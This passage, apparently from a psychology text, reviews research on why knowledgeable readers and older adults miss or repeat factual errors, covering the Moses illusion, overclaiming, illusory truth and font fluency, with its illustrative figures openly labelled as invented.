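His false alarms rise from 31 to 50, but his memory strength is unchanged, and his correct responses fall only from 138 to 134 out of 200. Looking at the false alarms alone would wrongly suggest that his expertise had damaged his memory.

Johnson and colleagues found this pattern using ROC analysis, which compares hits with false alarms across a range of thresholds instead of at just one. Fans had the same memory strength for logos in and outside their sport, but they struggled to tell whether a logo felt familiar because they had just studied it or because they had seen it for years. In a second experiment, which used game photographs they had never seen, fans recognised pictures from their own sport better, because their knowledge helped and they had no earlier exposure to confuse them.

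This was a conference poster, and it tested recognition, whereas Castel and colleagues asked people to recall teams. It is too early to say that the errors in recall also come only from a shift in criterion. The false alarms matter even if a shift in criterion explains them, because someone who relies on the fan to say which logos were in the set is worse off with 50 wrong inclusions than with 31.

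An expert reading text is most likely to go wrong by confusing what the page says with what she already knew. A doctor who has read a summary of a treatment may remember a warning about kidney disease that wasn't there, because such summaries usually include one. This extrapolates from logos to prose, and the experiments don't test it. If it holds, experts should be better at catching a false statement than at noticing that a true one is missing, and they would benefit from rereading the page before vouching for its contents.

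### Claims to know invented terms

According to *Expert Failure*, a post on Macmillan Learning's psychology forum, Stav Atir and colleagues found that people who consider themselves experts may claim knowledge of topics that don't exist. Psychologists call this overclaiming. Someone who believes he knows a lot about biology, for instance, may say he is familiar with a biological term that the researchers made up.

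Someone who claims to know an invented term might be bluffing to protect his reputation. To test this, Atir and colleagues warned one group that some of the terms on the list were invented. Anyone who was knowingly bluffing should then have been more careful, to avoid being caught. The warning didn't reduce overclaiming. Most of these people seem to have sincerely believed they knew the terms, perhaps because a plausible-sounding word in a familiar subject feels as vaguely recognizable as a real one they have half forgotten.

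The finding is about how expert people think they are, which is only loosely related to how much they know. Both a biologist and an enthusiast who has read two popular books on biology will usually think they know the subject. The finding therefore doesn't show that knowing more leads to more overclaiming. Someone who knows nearly all the real terms in a field can more easily notice one that doesn't belong.

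An invented term is harder to catch than an error such as "helium" in the formula for water. A biologist can catch the helium by recalling hydrogen, but she knows no fact that contradicts an invented term, so she has to notice that she has never seen it before. Not recognizing a term is only weak evidence that it is fake, because experts often meet unfamiliar but real terms in neighbouring specialisms and new papers. The sensible response is to look the term up, but readers who already feel they know it are the least likely to do so.

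## Older adults: what they miss and what they repeat

Older adults also know more than the students whom psychologists usually test. In *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, Coane and Umanath (2021) write that older adults can be considered "knowledge experts" with a vast and well-organised store of facts. In Coane and Umanath's earlier work, older adults correctly answered more than 60% of general knowledge questions that younger adults get right about 35% of the time.

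Older people's advantage in knowledge spans many subjects, such as rivers, authors and presidents, while a biologist's is limited to biology. But unlike expertise, age also brings losses. Older people remember recent events less well and more often have a name on the tip of the tongue. An older reader may know that Noah built the Ark and still be slow to think of him when a question about the Ark mentions Moses. On the retrieval view, this needn't do lasting harm if Noah comes to mind when the reader is later asked who built the Ark.

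### Errors in stories

In 2005 Marsh and colleagues tried the story procedure on healthy younger adults, healthy older adults, and people with very mild or mild dementia of the Alzheimer type. Participants listened to and read fictional stories containing correct and incorrect facts, then answered general knowledge questions. The healthy older adults picked up errors from the stories, but the errors affected their answers less than those of the younger adults.

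Everyone answered more questions correctly after a story had mentioned the answer. This was true even of people with dementia, at least when the fact was fairly well known. Overall, though, the stories influenced them less than they did the healthy participants, and influenced them most when something reminded them that the stories might contain the answers.

Marsh and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing general knowledge from episodic memory, which is memory for particular events, such as having read a certain sentence this morning. A story that correctly mentions Jupiter as the largest planet activates a fact the reader already knows, so she can benefit from it even if she forgets the story. But if the story says Saturn is the largest, her general knowledge doesn't contain that error, and she can repeat it only if she retains something from the story itself. People with a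 disease that damages memory for recent events should therefore be less likely to repeat planted errors, because they have forgotten them.

The same reasoning applies to children. In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) found that children of all ages benefited from hearing correct answers, but that older children remembered the misinformation better and were more suggestible on the later test. The older children presumably knew more about the world, but their better memory for the story evidently outweighed whatever protection that knowledge gave them.

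So healthy older adults might repeat fewer errors because they have a milder form of the change seen in people with dementia. The evidence doesn't favour the other explanation, that they read more carefully and catch the errors. Few studies have measured how often each age group catches such errors, and Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, describes their results as mixed. One found no difference between the ages, and another found that older adults catch fewer. Umanath and Marsh (2012) compared what happens in each age group after people notice that a text contradicts what they know.

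Catching only as many errors as younger readers is a poor result for older readers. They know more of the facts that could expose an error, so catching the same number means that they make less use of their knowledge while reading.

### More misses and fewer repeats

Umanath, Dolan and Marsh reported the clearest case of this in 2014. They gave older and younger adults Moses-style questions and later tested their memory for the facts involved. They wanted to know whether older adults' robust knowledge would protect them from the illusion or, failing that, stop them from repeating the errors afterwards.

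Older adults fell for the Moses illusion more often than younger adults did, which surprised the researchers. But after falling for it, they were less suggestible on the later test and more likely to recover and give the right answer. On this account, a typical older participant answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, then answers "Noah" when later asked who took the animals aboard.

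This result depends on the knowledge check, which the experiment itself had disturbed. People who had seen the faulty version of a question did worse when the check asked about that fact than they did on facts that the experiment hadn't touched:

| Correct on the knowledge check | Facts not met before | Facts met in a faulty question |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 84% | 77% |
| Younger adults | 74% | 66% |

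The first column gives the better estimate of what people knew when they arrived. The second is lower because missing an error can make people fail the check on a fact they knew, as Bottoms and colleagues described. Excluding those facts makes the illusion rate too low.

The age groups can be compared fairly only if the measure is too low by a similar amount in both. To show how misleading the comparison could otherwise be, the following example treats the table's percentages as counts of facts out of 100 and adds invented counts of missed errors. It assumes that the person had missed the error in every fact lost at the check.

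| Invented case | Facts known at the start | Errors missed on those facts | Facts lost at the check | Illusion rate after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 84 | 42 (50%) | 7 | 35 of 77 (45%) |
| Younger adults, similar loss | 74 | 30 (41%) | 8 | 22 of 66 (33%) |
| Younger adults, much larger loss | 74 | 30 (41%) | 20 | 10 of 54 (19%) |

The true gap between the groups here is 9 to 10 points. With similar losses, the experimenters would calculate a gap of about 12 points, which is close enough. If the younger adults had lost 20 facts, the calculated gap would have been 27 points, and the check would have created most of it. The actual losses were 7 and 8 points, so the check probably didn't create the older adults' disadvantage.

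The similar losses are also a reason not to overstate how well older adults recover. They were less likely than younger adults to give the planted error later, but a faulty question lowered their scores on the check by seven points, about as much as it lowered younger adults' scores. Both can be true because leaving the line blank or answering "Abraham" counts as incorrect but doesn't repeat the error.

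Politeness could explain both halves of the result if older adults are more reluctant than students to tell an experimenter that a question is wrong. They would appear to fall for the illusion but later say "Noah" because it had never confused them. The evidence against politeness as a general explanation of the illusion doesn't rule out a difference in manners between generations. Shafto's proofreading experiment, described below, is a better test because nobody has to contradict anyone.

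### Forgetting the story or knowing the answer

Umanath (2016), in *Age differences in suggestibility to contradictions of demonstrated knowledge*, used three experiments with fictional stories to examine whether older adults repeat fewer errors because they forget what they read. Older adults consistently showed more prior knowledge than younger adults and learned no less new information from the stories. If poor memory for the text had been protecting them from errors, they should have learned less.

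Older adults relied more than younger adults did on facts that were stably accessible, meaning facts they could reliably retrieve, and were less suggestible as a result. This advantage goes beyond knowing more facts. If a twenty-year-old and a seventy-year-old can both reliably name Jupiter as the largest planet, the seventy-year-old is more likely to stick with Jupiter after reading a story that names Saturn.

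The equal learning does not rule out a role for forgetting, because knowledge may also help people learn new facts. Umanath, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Older adults recover more marginal knowledge and use feedback more effectively*, suggest that older adults may have more related knowledge with which to integrate a new fact. Someone who has read about the planets for decades can connect a detail about Neptune to more of what they already know than a student can. This knowledge could make up for somewhat weaker memory of the story, so that older adults learn as many new facts from it. Knowledge would not help them remember the story's errors, so forgetting would still contribute something to their resistance to those errors.

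Evidence from another kind of task suggests that healthy older people can learn isolated facts well. The Association for Psychological Science's *Older Beats Younger When It Comes to Correcting Mistakes* describes an experiment in which participants answered general knowledge questions, saw the correct answer after each one, and later took a surprise retest. Older adults initially answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 26% for younger adults, and were also better at correcting their mistakes. Umanath, Barrett and colleagues likewise found that older adults made better use than younger adults of correct answers given as feedback.

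A seventy-year-old who can remember a correction after seeing it once on a screen probably retains something of a story she read half an hour ago. But memory for feedback probably overestimates memory for stories, because feedback states the right answer outright, just after people have tried to produce it, while a planted error is mentioned in passing in the middle of a plot.

The results from people with dementia are compatible with all this. Severe forgetting probably makes them less suggestible. The milder forgetting of healthy older adults may not have the same effect, and Umanath's experiments suggest that their resistance to errors comes more from knowledge than from forgetting.

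### Facts that come and go

Umanath, Barrett and colleagues also use the term "marginal knowledge" for facts that a person has stored but can't currently retrieve. Older adults seem to have a good deal of it. In Umanath's 2016 experiments, they gained access to more facts over time than younger adults did, and the later paper reports that this happened even across an hour.

To study marginal knowledge directly, Umanath, Barrett and colleagues tested 56 students with an average age of 19 and 33 older adults with an average age of 75. The procedure went as follows:

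1. Participants typed short answers to 100 general knowledge questions. Seventy were deliberately difficult, such as the last name of the author of the play *Our Town* (Wilder). Anyone who couldn't answer chose between "I don't know" and "I don't remember".
2. They spent five minutes on arithmetic or Sudoku.
3. They answered the same questions again, this time choosing from five options. Nobody had told them the correct answers in between.

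On the first attempt, older adults answered 23% of the difficult questions correctly and students 6%. Students replied "I don't know" to 65% of these questions and older adults to 34%. On the second test, both groups did better on questions where they had said they didn't remember than on those where they had said they didn't know. People can evidently tell, at least roughly, whether they don't know a fact or just can't recall it.

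Older adults tended to answer correctly more of the questions they had claimed not to know than the students did. This is hard to interpret with multiple choice, since a person with wide general knowledge can rule out unlikely options and guess from the rest. So in a third experiment, run online, the researchers asked for short answers both times and gave no feedback to one group, which contained 43 younger adults (average age 22) and 47 older adults (average age 67). The older adults still recovered answers they had failed to retrieve at first, even without answer options or feedback to help them.

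This could explain the Moses result without assuming that older adults were being polite. Readers of a faulty question have only a few seconds to think of Noah before they start on the number of animals. If older adults often need longer to recall a fact, they would think of Noah too late to notice the error but could still name him when asked directly afterwards. The older participants in Umanath, Dolan and Marsh's study would then both miss more errors and repeat fewer of them because they know many facts but recall them slowly. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it requires fewer assumptions than explaining the two findings separately.

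Recovery also makes the knowledge check less accurate. Suppose an older woman answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but could answer six more an hour later. The experimenter counts those six as facts she doesn't know. If she later resists the planted errors about them, her suggestibility will look low even for "unknown" facts, as it would if she were forgetting the stories. Some of the apparent evidence for forgetting could therefore come from knowledge that the check missed. Testing people more than once, and separately analysing the facts on which their answers don't change, avoids this mistake.

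### Errors that no lifelong fact exposes

Proofreading is a useful contrast because it asks people only to find and fix errors. Shafto gave 24 younger adults, aged 18 to 24, and 24 older adults, aged 64 to 79, four passages of about 350 words. Each passage contained eight spelling errors, eight grammar errors and eight errors of meaning. In one error of meaning, snow on a mountain was "never building up" instead of "ever building up". Bold italics marked the errors in two of the passages. Participants had seven minutes for each passage and wrote their corrections on the page.

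In the unmarked passages, the younger adults found and corrected 66% of the errors and the older adults 53%. The two groups did about equally well on spelling, but the older adults did worse on grammar and meaning, where readers have to relate several words to one another to notice an error. Both groups had trouble with errors of meaning, correcting only 39% of them overall, compared with 76% of spelling errors.

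Participants had more trouble noticing errors than correcting them. When the errors were marked, they failed to correct only 7% on average, but they overlooked 39% in the unmarked passages. Older adults did somewhat worse at both, so they weren't just struggling to think of the right word. Participants had a pen and instructions to mark every error, so politeness is unlikely to explain what the older adults missed.

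The older adults scored 21 out of 25 on a vocabulary test, compared with 17 for the younger adults, and within each group people with larger vocabularies were better proofreaders. When Shafto adjusted for vocabulary, the age difference in proofreading became more reliable. The older adults' knowledge of words had partly compensated for a decline in some other ability that proofreading requires. Shafto suspects that ability is attention, but the experiment didn't measure attention directly.

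The comparison may also have favoured the young because the harder passages came from psychology textbooks. The young readers were probably mostly Oxford undergraduates, and some may have been studying psychology.

Errors of meaning in a text often contradict another part of the text instead of a fact about the world. If a writer swaps "smokers" and "nonsmokers" in a sentence, the reader may have to remember an earlier sentence to notice. A 1993 experiment by Zabrucky and colleagues, which Shafto describes, tested both kinds of error. Older adults were as good as younger ones at noticing statements that violated general knowledge, but worse at noticing contradictions within a text, especially when the conflicting parts were far apart. Older readers' knowledge apparently helps them match younger readers only on errors that contradict what they know.

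General knowledge doesn't supply the correct answer when people are remembering events they witnessed. Guo, Peng and Zhu (2025), in *Age Differences in False Memories Induced by Misinformation*, tested 30 younger adults (average age 23) and 30 older adults (average age 70). Participants watched six events, such as a robbery, each shown as a sequence of 50 pictures. An hour later they read accounts of the same events, which the experimenters said came from another participant. Some details were wrong. For example, the pictures showed a girl putting cups of tea next to an ashtray, but the account might mention a coaster instead.

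The participants then took a test on the pictures. For each detail, they chose among the version in the pictures, the version in the account, and a third found in neither. Other questions covered details the account had described correctly, which gave a baseline for ordinary mistakes.

| Answers on the test | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading details: chose what the pictures showed | 57% | 36% |
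| Misleading details: chose the false detail | 36% | 52% |
| Misleading details: chose the third possibility | 7% | 13% |
| Accurate details: chose a given wrong option | 13% | 16% |

Researchers measure suggestibility by subtracting the baseline, which leaves 23 points for the younger adults and 36 for the older. The older adults made more mistakes of every kind, but they were also more misled. They could not use what they had learned in seventy years to check whether the girl had put the tea next to an ashtray.

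This reversal is the best evidence that forgetting does not fully explain the story experiments. If older adults resisted planted errors mainly because they forget them, they should also forget false details about a robbery, and they don't seem to. The difference is where the right answer is stored. The name of the largest planet is general knowledge that the reader acquired long ago, but to remember the tea tray she has to recall a picture she saw for 4.5 seconds, and that kind of memory weakens with age.

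Guo and colleagues' result agrees with most earlier work, including a meta-analysis they cite of 1,415 older and 2,119 younger adults, which found a moderate difference in the same direction. Jacoby, Bishara and colleagues (2005) made sure that both age groups had learned the original material equally well before a misleading cue appeared. Even then, older adults were ten times as likely to falsely remember the misleading information. They were also much less likely to improve their accuracy by declining to answer when allowed to.

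Not every study finds this difference, however. Guo and colleagues list several that found no age difference or found younger adults more misled, including a 2018 paper by Huff and Umanath. In another, younger adults reported more false memories than older adults after seeing the slides once, but older adults reported more after both groups had watched the slides repeatedly, until they recalled them perfectly. It isn't obvious why a stronger memory of the event should put older people at a relative disadvantage, but Guo and colleagues found something similar. The more a detail caught people's attention, the fewer false memories they had about it, but this helped older adults less than younger adults.

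*Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge* notes that measures that make people less suggestible about events don't always protect them from learning false facts. An older person may therefore have a poor record as an eyewitness and a good record of resisting false facts in stories, and neither record can be used to predict the other.

### What age stands for

Experimenters cannot assign age at random. Seventy-year-olds differ from twenty-year-olds in how much they know and how quickly they can use it, but they were also born decades earlier and went to different schools. None of the comparisons above separates these differences.

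Separating knowledge from the other effects of ageing is the easier part, because researchers can measure both. Shafto tried to do this by adjusting for vocabulary. In Goring (2023), *The Effect of Age, Syntax Complexity, and Cognitive Ability*, people with more crystallized intelligence (roughly, accumulated knowledge and vocabulary) more often detected false information in Moses-type questions. Among people with less prior knowledge, skill at problems that test rational thinking was the better predictor. If knowledge goes with better detection but older groups do no better or even worse, something else about being older must make detection worse. Slower retrieval and reduced attention are the obvious candidates. A single comparison of old and young readers shows only the net effect of knowledge and these other changes.

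The effect of birth decade is harder to remove. Coane and Umanath note that college students around 2013 were less likely than students in the late 1970s and early 1980s to know the name of the Lone Ranger's sidekick, and more likely to know the capital of Iraq. Many of those earlier students are now in their sixties and seventies. When they beat today's students on a question about old television, it may be because they watched it, and today's students won't gain that knowledge by growing old. A set of planted errors drawn from one generation's popular culture would make that generation look more knowledgeable. This is less of a problem for questions about planets and the Ark, though what schools teach has also changed.

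Differences in education can bias comparisons between age groups in either direction. In the first of the experiments on marginal knowledge, the older adults averaged 16.5 years of education and the students, who hadn't finished theirs, averaged 12.7. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the younger adults had more education, 16.8 years against 14.0, but the older adults still had more false memories after adjustment for this difference. The studies also rely on healthy volunteers. Guo and colleagues, for example, screened their older participants for cognitive impairment and excluded three who did badly on the control questions, so the results describe people who are ageing well.

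Umanath compared age groups only on facts that everyone can reliably retrieve (stably accessible knowledge). This controls for how much people know but not for how long they have known it. A student may have learned about Jupiter ten years ago, and a seventy-year-old sixty years ago, with many occasions since then to recall it. Teaching both groups the same new facts and planting errors about them a month later would help show whether this difference matters. If the older adults still repeated fewer errors, having known and recalled the facts for decades couldn't be the reason.

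## Which errors get past readers who know better

Some false statements get past most people who know the truth, while others fool almost no one. This partly explains why a biologist may catch one planted error about her own subject and miss the next, and why a seventy-year-old who has known the story of Noah's Ark since childhood may still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard.

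### Close in meaning, close in sound

Erickson and Mattson had already varied the error in 1981. In their third experiment, the man who took the animals aboard the ark was Moses in one version and Adam, Abraham or Nixon in others. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach's summary, people missed the error more often when the name was closer in meaning to Noah, and the illusion vanished with Nixon.

Nixon serves as a control because the sentence about him points to the same obvious answer as the one about Moses, so readers who skipped the name would have missed that error too. In 1990 van Oostendorp and de Mul likewise found that more people missed the error with Moses than with Adam, who has less in common with Noah.

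Shafto and MacKay found in 2000 that a wrong name is also harder to notice if it sounds like the right one, for example by having as many syllables or the same first vowel. Moses and Noah match on both, so similar sound as well as similar meaning hides the error in the standard question, and replacing Moses with Nixon changes both. Some other questions depend mainly on sound, such as one in Speckmann and Unkelbach's set about the instrument that made Lance Armstrong famous. The answer "trumpet" belongs to Louis Armstrong, who has little in common with the cyclist except a surname.

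Beucler and colleagues varied closeness more systematically in the last of their three experiments. For each of 20 questions, they chose one wrong word close to the right one and another further away. The Ark question named either Moses or Goliath, and a question about Cinderella's slipper named either Snow White or Pocahontas. Twenty-five people first rated how similar each faulty question was to the correct version, from 0 to 100, giving the close versions an average of 39 and the distant ones 23.

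Another 200 people then answered the questions, half of which contained an error. One group saw only the close errors and the other only the distant ones. Everyone answered some questions within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses. For the other questions, they had unlimited time and were told to think as deeply as possible.

| Faulty questions caught | Close error (Moses) | Distant error (Goliath) |
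|---|---|---|
| Five seconds, with a pattern to remember | 13.5% | 28.9% |
| Unlimited time | 30.1% | 47.2% |

Under time pressure, people caught about twice as many of the distant errors as of the close ones. But even with unlimited time, they caught fewer than half of the distant errors. Goliath, for example, is the giant whom David kills, and he has nothing to do with floods or animals. Readers can evidently miss an error that is some way from the truth if it comes from a broadly similar context.

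The similarity ratings are also surprisingly low. The raters saw the correct question together with its faulty versions, with the crucial names in capitals, and judged even the Moses version not very similar to the original. Moses and Noah are easy to tell apart when both names are on the page, but someone answering the question sees only one and has to recall the other.

### When a partial match is enough

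These results fit the partial-match account, which Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, call the best-supported explanation of the illusion. In Park and Reder's version, readers first make a rough comparison with memory. They then inspect the words carefully, and may find the wrong one, only if the fit is poor.

The rest of the sentence makes the error harder to notice. Reder and Cleeremans argued in 1990 that the illusion grows stronger as more of the words in a faulty question match the correct version. In the Ark question, everything except the name is correct.

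To apply this to novices and experts, using invented numbers, suppose a reader flags a claim when the name in it shares fewer than 60% of the features she has stored for the correct name.

| Invented case | Features stored | Features shared | Match | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice reads "Moses" for "Noah" | 10 | 7 | 70% | Passes |
| Expert reads "Moses" for "Noah" | 20 | 10 | 50% | Flagged |
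| Expert reads a closer error | 20 | 15 | 75% | Passes |

Suppose a novice knows ten things about Noah, and seven of them also fit Moses, such as that he is a man, he is in the Bible, and God speaks to him. An expert, perhaps a biblical scholar, knows ten more, of which only three fit Moses. Her extra knowledge lowers the overall match below the threshold for accepting the name, so she looks again. If the text instead named Noah's son Shem, who was also on the Ark, the error would get past even the scholar because father and son have so much in common.

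This would explain why the graduate students in Cantor and Marsh's experiment missed fewer errors in their own field but still missed some. It also suggests that experts will often catch crude errors that fool novices, and that the errors they miss tend to be ones only another expert could have thought of.

The scholar could catch Shem by raising her threshold to 80%, but she would then have more false alarms, since a true sentence in unfamiliar wording might match her memory at only 78%. Learning more about what distinguishes the truth from similar errors would help her without adding false alarms.

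The account's weakness is that nobody can count the features in a reader's memory. If eight of the scholar's ten extra facts had fitted both men, her match would have been 75% and she would have done worse than the novice. A defender of the theory can always choose the features, or the threshold, to suit the result. Similarity ratings like those Beucler and colleagues collected are a better guide, because raters give them before anyone knows which errors readers will miss.

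Some features also matter more than others. For this question, the most important fact about Noah is that he built the Ark, and a reader who gave it enough weight would never accept Moses. A word's weight may depend on its place in the sentence. Erickson and Mattson found that people missed the error only half as often in statements as in questions, and their statements put the wrong name at the beginning ("Moses took two animals..."). Brédart and Modolo later confirmed that the illusion depends partly on where the focus falls. In the question, the focus is on the number of animals, and Moses is part of the background.

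### Doubt at first sight

If the first pass finds a good match, the reader should have no reason to hesitate. Beucler and colleagues' other two experiments tested this, and also whether people need to reflect to catch the error. There was some reason to think they do, because people fall for the illusion more often when a second task occupies their attention, and people who can hold more in mind at once are better at avoiding it.

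Each experiment had 100 participants, who answered 20 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. They answered each question twice, first within a few seconds while remembering a pattern, and then without a time limit. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The second experiment had a shorter deadline and a harder pattern.

| | Five-second deadline | Four-second deadline |
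|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions caught at first | 20% | 13% |
| Faulty questions caught in the end | 36% | 34% |
| Sound questions right at first | 89% | 86% |
| First confidence, right answers to sound questions | 90 | 87 |
| First confidence, errors on faulty questions | 72 | 71 |

Reflection helped, but not very much. Participants still missed about two-thirds of the errors on a second look with no time limit, even though the instructions said that some questions were impossible to answer. Of the errors they eventually caught, participants had already caught an average of 46% at first sight when the deadline was five seconds. With a four-second deadline this fell to 28%, which suggests that some of the apparently instant catches in the earlier, five-second experiment were quick second thoughts.

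The average dip in confidence, from about 90 to about 72, is the evidence that people partly notice the error even when they miss it. But people who later changed a wrong answer to the right one had been much less confident from the start, while those who kept the wrong answer to the end had been only slightly less confident than people answering sound questions. In the five-second experiment, this small difference was no longer reliable once the researchers left out "don't know" responses.

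The doubt was also no greater for more distant errors. In the experiment that compared the two, people who missed a close error, such as Moses for Noah, were 74% confident on average, and people who missed a distant one, such as Goliath, were 73% confident. If the mismatch between the two names created a sense of conflict, Goliath should have produced more of it. People who got a sound question wrong, usually because they didn't know the answer, gave confidence ratings of only 40 to 60. People can tell fairly well when they lack a fact, but they are much worse at telling when they have failed to use one. Beucler and colleagues also caution that lower confidence needn't mean people consciously detected the error.

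### Claims read more than once

A sentence can also seem to fit because the reader has read it before. People judge repeated statements truer than new ones, a tendency psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth.

Believing what one hears often is quite a sensible rule of thumb. People hear that the capital of Argentina is Buenos Aires far more often than they hear that it is Lima, La Paz or Montevideo, because there is one true version and many false ones. The rule fails when someone repeats a falsehood, as advertisers and propagandists do, and the effect of the repetition can last for months.

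Researchers long assumed that repeating a claim makes it more believable only when people are unsure about it. A 2010 review of the experiments stated this as a condition of the effect. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, which Fazio, Brashier and two colleagues published in 2015, contradicted the assumption. Repeating a statement such as "A date is a dried plum" made young adults believe it more, even though they knew that a dried plum is a prune.

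Older adults may be different. Brashier (2018), in *Heuristics for Truth Across the Lifespan*, a doctoral thesis, describes two experiments that she had published the year before with Umanath, Cabeza and Marsh. They compared 40 students with 45 older adults, and then 42 students with 36 older adults. The procedure was as follows:

1. Participants rated how interesting they found 100 statements, half of them false, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". In the second experiment they did this twice.
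2. Immediately afterwards, or one to three days later in the second experiment, they rated these statements and new ones for truth, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).
3. They took a knowledge check on the facts behind the false statements. Each question offered the correct answer, the planted error and "don't know".

Here are the average truth ratings for the false statements, sorted by whether the participant passed the check on that fact.

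| False statements | New | Repeated | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| Younger adults, known facts | 3.06 | 3.31 | 0.25 |
| Younger adults, unknown facts | 3.94 | 4.17 | 0.23 |
| Older adults, known facts | 2.62 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Older adults, unknown facts | 3.69 | 4.00 | 0.31 |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
| Younger adults, known facts | 2.77 | 3.12 | 0.35 |
| Younger adults, unknown facts | 3.89 | 4.15 | 0.26 |
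| Older adults, known facts | 2.14 | 2.28 | 0.14 |
| Older adults, unknown facts | 3.57 | 3.85 | 0.28 |

Repetition raised the younger adults' ratings by about as much for facts they knew as for facts they didn't. Among older adults, it clearly raised ratings only for claims about facts they didn't know. Knowing the fact still had a much larger effect than repetition in both groups, lowering ratings by roughly 0.9 to 1.6 points. Even so, the students in the first experiment gave repeated falsehoods that they knew enough to reject an average rating of 3.31, only slightly on the "false" side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5.

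The difference between the age groups is somewhat uncertain. Older adults' ratings of known falsehoods rose slightly in both experiments, and the rises may be real but too small to detect reliably with about 40 people. The test of whether knowledge protects older adults more than younger ones was barely significant in the second experiment (p = 0.048) and not significant in the first (p = 0.15). The knowledge check also came last, so the false statements may have misled people about facts they had known. Those facts would then have been counted as unknown, making the known ones look better protected. The safest conclusion is that repetition has a smaller effect on what older adults know, perhaps close to none.

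This seems to conflict with the finding that older adults miss more errors in Moses questions, but the tasks differ. Rating whether a claim is true gives readers a reason to recall the fastest land animal, whereas answering a Moses question requires them to recall a number. Older adults may use their knowledge well when the task prompts them to, but poorly when it doesn't. Brashier suggests that their knowledge is also better rehearsed and organised, like an expert's, and so takes less effort to retrieve. That would favour the retrieval view.

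Repetition can be particularly harmful to older adults who lack knowledge of the subject. In a 2005 study by Skurnik and colleagues, people read claims such as "Corn chips contain twice as much fat as potato chips", each labeled false. After a delay, younger adults were better at rejecting a claim if they had seen it with its label three times rather than once, but older adults were more likely to call it true. The older adults presumably remembered the claim but forgot the label, and few people know enough about the fat content of corn chips to judge the claim without it.

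It is less clear how implausible a claim has to be before repetition stops making it more believable. Brashier writes that people don't come to believe claims like "The earth is a perfect square" however often they hear them, citing work by Pennycook and colleagues that was still in preparation. But repetition could make such a claim seem slightly less absurd without making people believe it. If the average rating rose from 1.1 to 1.3 (invented figures), people would still call the claim false, and an experiment would need many participants to detect the change.

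### Judging truth on first reading

The participants in those experiments first judged whether the statements were interesting, which gave them no reason to think about truth. Brashier then tested what happens when young adults judge truth the first time they see a claim. In her third experiment, about a hundred online participants saw 60 statements about fairly well-known facts. Half the participants rated the statements for interest and the other half for truth. Everyone then rated the truth of these statements and 60 new ones.

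When people had first rated statements for interest, they later rated repeated falsehoods as truer than new ones (2.85 versus 2.69), which is the usual effect of repetition. When they had first rated the statements for truth, the effect disappeared (2.69 versus 2.74).

Judging truth early may have helped for reasons other than knowledge. People took longer over truth ratings (5.5 seconds against 4.2), so they may have read more carefully or become warier in general. They may also have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent. To test whether knowledge was responsible, Brashier's next two experiments included facts that most people don't know. Greater care or suspicion should protect people from unfamiliar falsehoods too, while knowledge should help only when the reader knows the fact. The fourth experiment also changed the final task to a choice between "true" and "false", which made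 it harder to repeat an earlier rating.

The fifth, with 68 students, checked what each participant knew and gave the clearest result:

| First task | Known facts: new | Known facts: repeated | Unknown facts: new | Unknown facts: repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | 2.66 | 2.95 | 3.93 | 4.07 |
| Rate truth | 2.44 | 2.32 | 3.87 | 4.02 |

Repetition raised the ratings of unknown claims by about 0.15 in both groups, so the early truth judgement helped only with known claims. The fourth experiment showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant, and the experiment estimated knowledge from other people's answers. Students who had first rated the claims for interest called 46% of new falsehoods about well-known facts true, and 56% of repeated ones. Among students who had first rated them for truth, the figures were 46% and 43%.

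This is good evidence that people often have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. Asking them once whether a claim is true seems to be enough to make them use it, and the benefit carries over to the next time they see the claim. Similarly, readers who check a story sentence by sentence learn fewer errors from it. But the participants gave their final ratings in the same session, so the experiments don't show how long the protection lasts. Nobody can judge every claim they come across, and Brashier recommends saving the effort for important decisions on subjects the reader knows something about.

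In the thesis, Brashier also paired obscure statements with photographs of faces whose expressions had nothing to do with the statements' content. Young adults rated claims beside angry or frightened faces as less true than claims beside neutral ones, and happy faces made no difference. The expressions did not affect older adults' ratings. Almost nobody could have known whether the statements were true, so something other than knowledge must have made the older participants resistant to the irrelevant cue.

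### Type that is hard to read

Song and Schwarz reasoned that clear print, like repetition, should make a sentence easier to process, and that people who find a question hard to read might feel less sure of their first answer and reconsider it. They printed questions in either black Arial or a grey script font that imitates brush strokes. Ten students had rated how easy the fonts were to read on a scale from 1 to 7, giving Arial an average of 6.8 and the script font 4.2.

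In the first experiment, 32 students answered two questions. One was the Moses question, and the other was a sound question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. A second experiment, with 60 students, replaced the Moses question with one about what swallowed Joshua in the Bible. (It was Jonah who ended up inside the fish.)

| | Easy font | Hard font |
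|---|---|---|
| Answered the Moses question "two" | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Moses: said "can't say" | 1 of 17 (6%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Answered "Switzerland", first experiment | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Answered the Joshua question "whale" or "fish" | 14 of 30 (47%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Joshua: said "can't say" | 7 of 30 (23%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Answered "Switzerland", second experiment | 19 of 30 (63%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

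The hard font made people less likely to fall for the error, but it also made them less likely to name Switzerland. Song and Schwarz use this to rule out the idea that a difficult font merely makes people pay more attention, since more attention shouldn't make it harder to recall where cuckoo clocks come from. They think a question that is hard to read feels unfamiliar, so people distrust whatever answer comes to mind, right or wrong. In the partial-match account, the font raises the threshold without changing what the reader knows.

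This tradeoff is bad when errors are rare. Suppose a quiz had 100 questions, five of them faulty, and the percentages from the first experiment held. Switching to the hard-to-read font would raise the number of errors caught from less than one to two, but it would lower the number of sound questions answered correctly from about 84 to about 50.

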